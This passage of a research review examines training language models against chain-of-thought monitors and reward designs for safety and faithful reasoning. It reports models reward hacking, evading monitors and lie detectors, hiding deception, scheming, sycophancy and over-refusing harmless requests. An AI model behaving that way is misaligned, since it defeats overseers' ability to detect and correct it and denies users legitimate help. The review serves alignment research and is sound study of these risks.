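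The rule is hard to follow completely. If developers fix only the flaws that a trace monitor finds, training can still reinforce the cheats it misses. Users' choices between answers also put some pressure on the traces if users read summaries of them before choosing. Baker and colleagues list both possibilities but had found no evidence that fixing flagged flaws had this effect. Mowshowitz counts any use of the monitor's findings that affects a model as pressure, so developers would have to limit even ordinary debugging. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a forum post that reviews the debate, notes that Anthropic has broken even the simpler rule by accident.

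Following the rule does not guarantee an informative trace either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the trace. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models only on flawed output rewards and found that a trace monitor flagged just 18% of the resulting reward hacking on average. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training against monitors that read only the output can also produce obfuscated traces.

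### Should developers ever train on a monitor's signal?

The case for sometimes penalising suspicious thoughts starts from the fact that all training relies on imperfect proxies for what developers want. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no reason in principle to allow training on a model's behaviour but forbid training on its internal activity. He thinks the choice depends on what each kind of training does in practice. The same reasoning extends to reasoning traces, although Nanda agrees that training on them differs greatly in practice from training on final outputs.

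Bronson Schoen, another safety researcher, replied that developers need at least one detector that they have not trained against. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still check the trace, and one who trains on the trace might still check the network's internal activity. If the developer trains on all of these and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no independent way to tell whether it has stopped or become hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that there is no strong principled objection to training on traces, but considers them the best candidate for the detector to leave out of training. Nanda answers that internal activity can be read in many ways, so training against one probe may leave others working. How much protection this gives depends on whether the remaining probes tend to miss the same things.

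A second argument is that combining several good monitors may make cheating harder to learn than honesty. Josh Levy, commenting on the OpenAI experiment, suggested that the agent might have found it easier to solve the problems honestly if the monitor had also read its actions. The forum post cites an Anthropic experiment that fits this idea, in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws into code while evading monitors. The model used its reasoning to get better at this when only its output or only its reasoning was monitored, but when both were monitored, it could not do so without alerting the reasoning monitor.

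The post also describes work by the research organisation FAR.AI on lie detectors that read a network's internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. Models lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, when a strong KL penalty kept them close to an honest original model, or when the researchers did not train them on their own fresh attempts. The first two conditions correspond to a high q and a high β in the invented example.

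*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found obfuscation in a more realistic coding task, where models learned to cheat by writing the tests' expected answers into their code. Some models trained against a deception detector stayed honest, while others learned to evade it through changes in their internal activity or in the text they produced. According to the forum post, combining a strong detector penalty with a strong KL penalty also produced honest models in this task.

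These results are strong evidence that training against a detector does not always fail. But the researchers knew which statements were lies and which programs cheated, so they could tell when a detector was accurate enough. A developer who lacks that information cannot safely assume that it is, and a model that lies in up to a quarter of cases is still far from reliable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports some success in repairing a small model trained against a monitor, so the damage may not always be permanent, but a developer would have to notice the damage before repairing it.

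Developers can also respond to an alarm without penalising the trace. They could fix the flaw in the task, discard the flagged attempt, or write down the principle the model violated and train the model on it. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* (2025) includes a proposal meant to improve behaviour without making bad behaviour harder for the developer to notice. These methods probably create less pressure to hide than a direct penalty, but they still depend on the monitor's alarms, so they don't address cheating that the monitor misses. There is little evidence on which method works best. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes general understanding of the question as limited and provides three test environments for studying it, covering coding, medical chat and biography writing.

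Matt MacDermott proposes using a detector to reject finished models instead of to train them. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training plans would produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The probability that a model which passes is aligned is then

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

If the developer instead trains against the test and it is easy to fool, nearly every model will pass, and the probability that a passing model is aligned falls back to 10%. Rejection keeps the test informative because no model has been trained on its results, but half the accepted models are still misaligned. A second test of the same quality would raise the probability to 90%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Repeated rejection also selects for models that can pass, so the forum post cites Beren Millidge's suggestion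 that models should face more scrutiny the more rounds of adjustment they have been through.

Schoen also worries about how companies would use any exception to the rule. Schoen argues that, in practice, developers treat a useful technique as safe until someone shows that it causes obfuscation, when the developers should have to show that it doesn't. The forum post reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that developers should probably train on some monitor signals and keep others for evaluation, but it describes a direct penalty for detected misbehaviour as one of the worst ways to do this. It suggests that rewarding a trace for being legible may be much safer than penalising signs of cheating, because legibility rarely conflicts with getting the answer right. In the OpenAI experiment the two rewards did conflict, because the tests rewarded the agent for cheating and the monitor penalised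 it only for revealing the plan.

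## Safety training that rewards the answer but also changes the trace

A chat model deciding whether to help with a request can err by helping someone do harm or by *over-refusing*. Over-refusing means turning down a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a server. A developer can reward the decision, the deliberation in the trace, or both. If the reward covers only the decision, the model can use whatever reasoning works. Rewarding the deliberation gives the model more feedback, but may produce reasoning written for show.

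### Learning to reason over a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 and its other early reasoning models to apply its safety policies. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, put the relevant policy text in its instructions, and collected traces that cited the policy, along with the answers that followed. A grader with access to the policy filtered these examples. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate the remaining traces and answers without the policy text in its instructions, so the model had to learn the policy itself. Finally, the same grader supplied a reward for reinforcement learning.

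The imitation stage shapes the trace directly, without any reward. OpenAI's post does not specify whether the grader also reads the trace during reinforcement learning. If it does, citing the policy can earn reward by itself. Otherwise, citing the policy earns reward only when it leads to a better decision.

In one published example, a user wrote in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask how to take payments for a pornographic website without being traced by the police. The trace shows o1 decoding the message, recognising the trick, working through the policy and deciding to refuse. On standard tests, o1 resisted more attempts to get around its safety training than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, without refusing more harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

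In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research later used this kind of training to teach o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short policy against deception. After training, covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In conversations that resembled real use, deception fell proportionally less, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

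The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers edited this recognition out of the traces and decreased when they added it. The traces therefore influenced what the models did, but some of the improvement may disappear when a model doesn't suspect a test. OpenAI also repeats its warning against training pressure on traces, even though this method begins by teaching the model what to write in them. A model that quotes an honesty policy in its trace before acting honestly could be applying the policy or just reciting it.

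### Paying only for the decision

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, published an open method called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). It starts with light imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces and continues with GRPO. The reward is

R = R_format × R_safety for harmful requests

R = R_format × R_task for harmless requests

R_format is 1 if the response has the proper reasoning tags and 0 otherwise. R_task is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer completes the task. For R_safety, an automated moderation tool rates the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and hate. R_safety is 1 if the highest rating, h, is below 0.1, and 1 − h otherwise. Because the scores are multiplied, a response without the proper tags gets no reward, and a model cannot use correct tags to make up for a harmful answer.

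None of these scores depends on the contents of the trace. The trace could contain a detailed plan for a crime, and a polite refusal after it would still get the highest score.

When Kim and colleagues trained a model only on harmful requests, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. The model had learned to refuse everything, including harmless requests, because refusing always earned the reward during training and required no thought. Adding harmless and ambiguous requests fixed this, because the model then had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to score well. The traces grew longer as the team added more harmless requests. Rewarding the answer can therefore encourage deliberation, but only if the training tasks make deliberation useful.

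The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with models trained on the same requests by imitation, preference optimisation, or reinforcement learning without a trace. TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. It also did better than an 8-billion-parameter model with a specialised defence against such attacks. The version trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests averaged 290 tokens of reasoning on requests for hate speech, which are easy to judge, and 457 on requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional.

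In one attack, another model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until it works. When the trace was complete, TARS withstood this attack 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained by imitation. In a second attack, a string of optimised characters pushes the model to start complying where its reasoning should be. TARS withstood this attack 93% of the time and the imitation-trained model 83%, again with a complete trace. But the second attack also prevented TARS from finishing its trace in about 31% of responses, and 84% of those responses were safe.

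Some of the attacked responses contained a full harmful answer in place of the trace, followed by a safe answer after the closing tag. This protects a user who sees only the final answer, but a monitor that predicted the model's decision from the trace would have been wrong on these responses.

### Paying for the deliberation as well

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, treat such contradictions as a failure that training should remove. They use "deceptive safety alignment" for any case where the trace or the answer is safe and the other is unsafe. The term is too strong for what they measure, because a model that starts to go along with a request and then honestly changes its mind can also be counted as deceptive.

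Their method, SARA, gives half of the reward for the trace. For harmful requests,

R = ½ · R_trace · (1 − k ÷ N) + ½ · R_answer

R_trace and R_answer are safety scores from 0 to 1, N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number of sentences before the first one in which the model recognises the harm and turns away from it. If that sentence is the fifth of 20, k is 4, and with a trace score of 0.9 and an answer score of 1, the total is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.86. If the model doesn't recognise the harm in any sentence, the trace adds nothing to the total.

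The formula doesn't compare the trace with the answer, although the method is meant to make them agree. A perfect trace followed by a harmful answer earns 0.5, the same as a trace with no mention of the harm followed by a safe answer.

Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with four versions of the reward and kept the other settings the same. They tested it on ordinary harmful requests and under *prefilling*, an attack in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's trace.

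| What the reward scored | Safety-aware traces, prefilled | Safe answers, prefilled | Safe answers, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.8% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Safety of the whole trace only | 64.2% | 99.4% | 97.4% |
| Early recognition of harm only | 71.6% | 93.3% | 87.4% |
| All three combined | 75.1% | 97.4% | 95.4% |

Rewarding only the safety of the whole trace made answers about as safe as rewarding the answers themselves did. Rewarding early recognition of harm transferred less well to the answers, as the model learned to write a sentence recognising harm more reliably than it learned to act on it.

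The combined reward gave the best traces but less safe answers than the answer-only reward. Although the counts are small, unsafe answers rose on both tests, from about 2 to 8 of the 313 prefilled requests and from 6 to 23 of the 500 ordinary ones. The trace results are also weaker than they appear, because the judge that looked for safety-aware sentences in the evaluation had also helped set the reward. A model that learned to write sentences this judge counts as safety-aware would score well whether or not those sentences influenced its answers.

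The benefit of SARA for decisions on harmless requests depended on the model. The 8-billion-parameter model was much more helpful when trained with SARA than when trained on answers alone, scoring 91 instead of 67 on one difficult set. A 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with SARA on the same set, at 97 instead of almost 100.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) reports better results from a more detailed reward. A language model grades whether the trace assesses the request's safety, whether the trace and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer is useful. The method also uses the one-sided gradient projection described earlier to keep safety training from interfering with general reasoning.

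On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the share of safe traces rose from 38% to 73% and the share of safe answers from 94.6% to 98.8%. In this design, grading the trace made the answers safer. When the team removed only the score for safety reasoning from the reward for a model with 7 billion parameters, answer safety on a set of disguised harmful requests fell from 98.4% to 89.6%. When they removed only the score for agreement, it fell to 93.2%.

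SAVeR² and SARA may disagree because their experiments made different comparisons. In the SARA experiment, the answer-only reward had already made about 99% of answers safe, which left little room for improvement. The SAVeR² experiment removed one of several scores and did not test a reward for safe and useful answers alone. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found that scoring the trace and answer together gave better safety and mathematics results than imitation, but it also had no answer-only version to show what scoring the trace contributed.

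SAVeR² also made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests. The original model refused about 5% of them. After safety training it refused 48%, and adding harmless examples with their own rewards reduced this only to 22%. A report of safer answers means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests, because a model could avoid every unsafe answer by refusing everything.

### Paying for the opposite kind of trace

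Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. Their method, SEAR, does the reverse of SARA. On harmful requests, it rewards the trace for exploring harmful ideas, up to a limit, and the answer for being safe. They expect a model that has thought through the harmful reading of a request to be better at recognising when a request is harmless.

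The researchers first added the two scores and applied the total to every token. Answer safety soon reached its maximum, but the traces kept getting more harmful, even on harmless requests. Answers to harmless requests also became less helpful. The researchers then calculated separate advantages for the trace and the answer and applied each to its own tokens, which stabilised training.

The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless requests, compared with 0.892 for a version rewarded only for its answers. SEAR was also safer when an attacker wrote the opening of its trace. Its answer-safety scores on two sets of requests were 0.901 and 0.815, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the answer-only version.

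SARA and SEAR rewarded opposite kinds of traces, but both improved some measures of good decisions. At least in small models, a safe decision evidently doesn't require a safe-looking trace. The model trained with SEAR routinely writes out harmful plans before refusing, so a monitor that looks for harmful intentions would flag many well-behaved runs. SARA instead trains the trace to show concern early, which may lead a monitor to miss harmful answers.

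### How an output reward reaches the trace

Training a model against a monitor that sees only its output can still obfuscate its reasoning trace, even though leaving the trace out of the reward seems to avoid both problems. OpenAI had recommended leaving it out after its experiment with penalties on suspicious thoughts. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways the obfuscation can happen.

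Safety training that rewards only the output can also change the trace in two ways. First, the same parameters produce both, so a model trained to make its outputs look safe may start to make its traces look safe too. Second, the model writes its output after its trace, so a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces the trace along with the output.

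These are the two routes described earlier, but here the influence runs from the output to the trace. The habit spreads when an update to the probability of the output, π(y | x, z), also changes the probability of the trace, π(z | x). Reinforcement through the text changes π(z | x) directly.

Reinforcement through the text can occur even when no grader reads the trace, as an invented example shows. Suppose a coding agent cheats in every attempt and then writes a summary of its work, which a monitor checks. The summary looks innocent 60% of the time when the trace mentions the cheat and 90% of the time when it doesn't, because the agent is less likely to admit the cheat in the summary if it hasn't already done so in the trace. An innocent-looking summary earns 1 point, and any other earns 0. With equal numbers of both kinds of trace, the average reward is 0.75, so traces that omit the cheat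 have an average advantage of +0.15 and those that mention it have −0.15. In the simple model of training used for the coding agent, traces that omit the cheat make up 95% of the total by time 10, although the agent cheats as often as before.

Kim and Kumar saw a similar effect by accident. Before they separated the advantages, they tried ignoring attempts whose answers already had the highest safety score. The traces then became less harmful during training, even though more harmful traces earned a higher reward. They attribute this to the fact that safe traces and safe answers were strongly linked in the starting model, so training for safe answers also favoured safe traces.

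TARS also depends on reinforcement through the text. Its answer reward strengthens deliberation that leads to good decisions, but the reward is the same whether a trace helped the model decide well or helped it look innocent by leaving something out. The risk is greatest when the output grader can be fooled. If the grader always recognised a cheat, leaving it out of the trace would not increase the reward.

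Each mechanism has its own remedy. In *mind-and-face* training, separate networks write the trace and the output, so habits learned in writing the output do not spread to the trace through shared parameters. In *reward targeting*, the penalty for a bad-looking output applies only to the output tokens, so the trace gets no credit for making the output look safe. The reward for completing the task can still train the trace. Reward targeting alone would not stop habits from spreading through shared parameters.

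*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that its mitigations achieved a Pareto improvement over regular training on monitorability and task performance, so a developer could improve one without sacrificing the other. This is encouraging because it suggests that regular training reduces monitorability partly without any gain in task performance. The result doesn't establish what a safety-trained chat model would lose under these mitigations. If the safety score in TARS were a targeted penalty, it could no longer reinforce the deliberation that led to a refusal, which is the main benefit of TARS.

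### The case for one consistent character

Developers may also have a reason to shape the trace on purpose. Many train their models to have a stable character, such as an honest and considerate assistant. In some models the trace reads as if that assistant were thinking, while in others it reads like a detached planner's notes on what the assistant should say. If both kinds of model are rewarded for the same honest answer, training may strengthen honest motives in the first but, in the second, only the skill of predicting what an honest assistant would say. That skill might fail, or serve another purpose, in situations unlike those in training. If so, a developer should train the same character into the trace and the output, and accept some loss of monitorability.

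The argument depends on an unproven claim about what training reinforces. A model might learn to write its trace in the assistant's voice, as it did for its answers, while something else determines its decisions. OpenAI's models have fairly stable characters even though their traces often read like a planner's notes. Training the trace to sound like a good assistant also removes one way to check whether the model is a good assistant.

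The existing results are mixed. Removing the score for agreement between trace and answer made the SAVeR² model's answers less safe, as the argument predicts. But SEAR trained a model to write harmful traces and safe answers, an extreme inconsistency, and that model resisted prefilling better than one rewarded only for its answers. Neither experiment tested character more broadly, such as honesty over a long task.

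A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same tasks. The first would learn the character only in its outputs, with no training on its trace, the second would learn it in both, and the third would learn it in conversations without a trace. Researchers would check whether the third copy also showed the character once it began to reason. They would then give all three copies unfamiliar tasks with opportunities for misbehaviour that the researchers could detect without reading the trace. The results would support the argument if the copy trained on both outputs and trace misbehaved least and a monitor could still catch its remaining misbehaviour from the trace. To test whether the principles in that copy's trace affected its decisions, the researchers could delete them partway through and see whether the decisions changed.

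## Rewarding traces that the answer depends on

Researchers can delete part of a trace to see whether the output changes, and they can also turn this test into a reward. A model would then get no reward for text it ignores. How much this reward could add depends on how traces change when only the output is rewarded. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check, and rewarded only the answer.

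### Two measures of a useful trace

*Causal importance of reasoning* measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record pₖ, the probability of the answer it originally gave. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens, and average over the cuts:

causal importance = (1 ÷ T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

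JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(a, b) = H((a + b) ÷ 2) − (H(a) + H(b)) ÷ 2, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when a and b are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. The table applies the formula to three invented traces, each cut at the end of every quarter.

| Trace | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | Whole | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
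| Works towards the answer | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 0.27 |
| Answer settled from the start | 85% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.001 |
| Nothing useful until the last quarter | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.40 |

The first trace's four divergences are 0.531, 0.397, 0.147 and 0, which average 0.27. The second trace scores close to zero because the model would have given the same answer without most of it. The third scores highest, although a reader would learn more from the first.

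*Sufficiency of reasoning* measures whether the trace contains enough for someone else to reach an answer. The researchers remove any exact statement of the answer, then ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the remaining reasoning to a conclusion, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two conclusions match and 0 if they don't. One trace for a small sudoku contained only the rules and a plan to "deduce the missing numbers". GPT-4o-mini might solve the puzzle when it is given the question, but it can't solve it from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can score 1 with steps missing.

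### What output rewards did to the traces

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Scores that started low rarely recovered. In a run with another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, the trace for one number puzzle ended up as the words "reasoning process here", a placeholder from the prompt.

To test whether such traces improved accuracy, the team trained separate models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models trained with a trace were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than those trained without one. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, models trained with a trace were 18 points more accurate.

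The policy gradient helps explain this. Suppose informative and vague traces are equally common, and lead to correct answers 80% and 30% of the time. Their average advantages are then +0.25 and −0.25, so the output reward favours informative traces. If both kinds lead to correct answers 60% of the time, both averages are 0 and the output reward favours neither. The model can still become more accurate by changing how it answers, while its traces drift.

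On the hardest problems in the MATH set, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, instead of declining, as accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Across the ReasoningGym tasks, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. These results fit the idea that output rewards improve traces when the model needs them to succeed.

Larger models also write performative text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that several families of reasoning models switch abruptly from temporary guesses to a stable answer, often within one step and well before the trace ends. Later steps don't change the probability of the answer. Stopping at the transition shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

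Boppana and colleagues, who found more performative text on easy questions, also compared models of different sizes on the same recall questions. Near the start of the trace, a probe identified the final answer much more accurately in the largest model (671 billion parameters) than in the smallest (1.5 billion). As models learn more, they may need their traces for fewer questions. But backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found large shifts in the model's internal answer, so these seem to reflect real uncertainty. Neither study isolates the effect of output rewards, since DeepSeek-R1, for example, also received trace rewards for language and harmlessness.

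### Adding the measures to the reward

Yu and colleagues next added one of the measures to the output reward:

R = R_output + α · sufficiency, or R = R_output + β · causal importance

A weight of 1 worked best for both rewards. Each reward raised its own measure and generally the other one too, while final accuracy stayed close to that of training on outputs alone. Accuracy also held up in three more runs with the causal importance reward, although it rose more slowly at first. The team did not repeat the sufficiency runs because of the cost of calling the second model.

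A model could exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, so that the second model would see the question both times. The team tested the trained models with a stricter version of the reward that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. Traces from both kinds of training contained more concrete steps and calculations.

Concrete steps can still be wrong. In one published trace from this part of the study, the model tries to count the 1s in the binary form of 102,202,527 and reports 16, but the correct number is 17. Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid. However, a monitor can catch a specific error more easily than it can evaluate a vague statement that the model will do the calculation.

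Accuracy unsurprisingly held on tasks where the answer barely depended on the trace, since rewriting the trace could do little damage. The rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, because they favour traces that influence or explain an answer but contain no information about how to find the right one. If all four attempts at a problem fail and two have sufficient traces, GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so training reinforces clearer wrong solutions.

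A few examples of good reasoning can supply that information. The team took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near 0 and collected traces from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They asked it to explain its steps as if teaching a student. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate these traces, but not the answers that followed, and continued training it with output rewards alone.

| Example traces | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
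|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The measures kept rising during the reinforcement learning stage, although the reward did not score the trace. Once the model could write traces that helped it solve the problems, the output reward could reinforce them. On these tasks, the model had therefore lacked a workable method, which a trace reward could not provide.

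### How a truncation reward can empty the trace

Later experiments gave less support for rewarding causal importance. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on number grids and on logic puzzles about siblings, friends and colleagues. The model received the extra reward only when its answer was correct. It was then tested on five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

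| Reward | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles | Average trace length | Informative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 41.8% | 1,890 tokens | 52% |
| Output plus causal importance | 34.2% | 316 tokens | 31% |
| Output plus CRoS | 46.8% | 1,762 tokens | 54% |

The model trained for causal importance was less accurate than the original, which scored 37.0%, and only 30% of its traces explicitly derived the final answer. The reward depends on the difference between a partial trace and a whole one, so a model can raise it by making the early part less useful, as in the last row of the truncation example. The two teams may have got such different results because their models' traces were different to begin with. Many of the Qwen traces were already vague, so adding calculations was a way to make the answer depend on them, while Gemma's were long and had more content to remove.

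The loss of accuracy also depended on the training tasks. When the team trained Gemma only on the number grids, the causal importance reward raised accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles to 43.4%, compared with 39.2% for output rewards alone.

Their alternative, CRoS, shuffles the steps of the trace instead of deleting any. The score is

F = ℓ(original order) − average ℓ(shuffled orders)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A high score means that the answer becomes less likely when the same steps appear in the wrong order. The team ranks the correct attempts by F and adds between −0.3 and +0.3 to their rewards. Since the highest-scoring wrong answer still earns less than the lowest-scoring correct one, a model cannot use this bonus to make up for failure on the same problem.

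The accuracy advantage over output rewards shrank from 5 points to 1.3 when the team used 500 test questions per puzzle type instead of 100. The score also doesn't fully capture what it is meant to measure, because a frozen copy of the original model calculates ℓ. F therefore shows whether the order of the steps matters to that copy, not to the trained model, which could have settled on its answer earlier.

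In a separate test, the team added a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, the trace acknowledged it 34.0% of the time after CRoS training, 18.8% after training on outputs alone and 10.7% after training for causal importance. But CRoS also made the model more sycophantic (a score of 0.218, compared with 0.139 for output rewards) and less likely to decline unanswerable questions. If the sycophancy score is the share of questions on which the model follows the hint, multiplying the averages suggests that the model followed a hint without admitting it on about 14% of questions after CRoS and 11% after output rewards. A monitor would then catch a larger share of hint-following after CRoS but also miss more cases in total.

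### Depending on text, whatever it says

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried a simpler reward on a different kind of decision. An assistant follows a group conversation and must choose at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right only about 13% of the time. Starting from Qwen3-8B, they used GRPO with the reward

R = 1[decision correct] · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

where dep is 1 if the decision after the full trace differs from the decision after a truncated one. A correct decision that depends on the rest of the trace earns 1.3, any other correct decision earns 1, and a wrong one earns nothing.

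The faithfulness reward produced no measurable gain. On a score from 0 to 1 that weights speaking and silence equally, the original model reached 0.536, a model rewarded only for correct decisions reached 0.520, and models trained with two versions of the faithfulness reward reached 0.549 and 0.500. These differences are within the variation between training runs.

The reward lacked a *content control*, a comparison that separates the effect of the trace's content from the effect of having a trace. Mendi and Bent found that cutting the original model's traces in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without reasoning, this model speaks at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, so anything that disrupts the trace pushes it towards speaking.

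Suppose the model earns the bonus by correctly staying silent after its full trace and speaking when the trace is cut short. If it also speaks after filler, the result may show only that it needs an intact block of reasoning to stay silent. A model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of some text, regardless of its content.

Mendi and Bent estimate the influence of the content by subtracting the rate at which truncation changes decisions (27.7%) from the rate with filler (40.3%), which gives 12.6 percentage points. This gap shows how much more stable the decision is with the first half of the real trace than with filler. The training reward favors a smaller gap because it gives a bonus when the decision changes after only the first half remains. If truncation came to change 40.3% of decisions and the filler rate stayed the same, the model would receive more bonuses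 and the gap would fall to 0. A better reward would need to include the filler comparison during training, which would require extra answers from the model for each attempt.

The results also varied widely across training runs with different random seeds. The table gives the gap for three runs with each reward.

| Run | Correct decisions only | With the faithfulness bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
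| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Training only the second pair would have shown a large benefit, and training only the third would have shown a loss. Testing more conversations would not fix this, because it would measure the same two models more precisely without showing what another run would produce. The bonus may have made the gap more consistently positive, but three runs are too few to establish that. All six gaps are below the original model's 0.126.

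The original model also needed less repair than many of the Qwen2.5-3B models. Until three-quarters of the way through the trace, a probe could predict its decision only slightly better than a classifier that read the conversation, but at the end the probe could predict it almost perfectly. The decision therefore seems to have formed during the reasoning. Even so, a version of the model trained to decide without a trace scored 0.620, higher than any of the reasoning versions. For this task, a developer who wanted a trace to inspect would have to accept worse decisions.

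### Training data can matter as much as the reward

Output rewards sometimes make traces easier to monitor, depending on the training data. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models on different kinds of data, rewarding only correct answers and proper format. They measured monitorability with g-mean squared, mostly using questions with planted hints. The table gives averages for the two models on science, coding and general questions.

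| Training data | Best gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following tasks, which ask the model to satisfy stated requirements, also helped when added later. For Qwen3-4B, the best score was 0.542 after training on the other three task types and 0.639 after a further 600 steps on instruction-following. The extra training alone may account for some of that increase, and picking the best checkpoint somewhat overstates all of these gains.

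Monitorability did not reliably improve with performance. Instruction-following training made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces easier to monitor but substantially reduced its performance on other tasks. The same model's average monitorability was higher after training on easy mathematics problems (0.39) than after training on hard ones (0.21), where correct answers were too rare for the model to learn much from the reward.

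The gains do not necessarily mean that the answer depended more on the trace. Models with higher monitorability tended to give less varied responses and attend more to the prompt, while their answers often attended less to the trace. Because the hints are in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt may mention them more often without using its trace to decide. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. They also tested directly whether the answer depended on the trace, by changing the conclusion at the end of the trace and checking whether the answer changed to match. The two tests mostly agreed for Qwen3-4B, but for the smaller model they agreed on mathematics and less consistently elsewhere.

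### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings another

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to score better on one test of faithfulness also improves its scores on others. If all the tests measured the same property, a developer could reward the easiest one to run and expect the rest to improve. Using a framework called FaithMATE, the researchers sampled several traces for each question and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The experiments covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

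*Contextual* tests alter the text of the trace, for example by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. *Parametric* tests make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of the trace and check whether its answer changes. If the answer changes for two of five steps, the trace scores 0.4.

Training on a contextual test improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 comparisons, and training on the parametric test improved contextual scores in 47 of 55. Training on one contextual test improved scores on the others less reliably, in 96 of 144 comparisons. The clearest conflict was that training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. A faithful answer should change when a step becomes false but stay the same when a step is reworded. A model that learns to react to any change can therefore improve on the mistake test and get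 worse on the paraphrase test.

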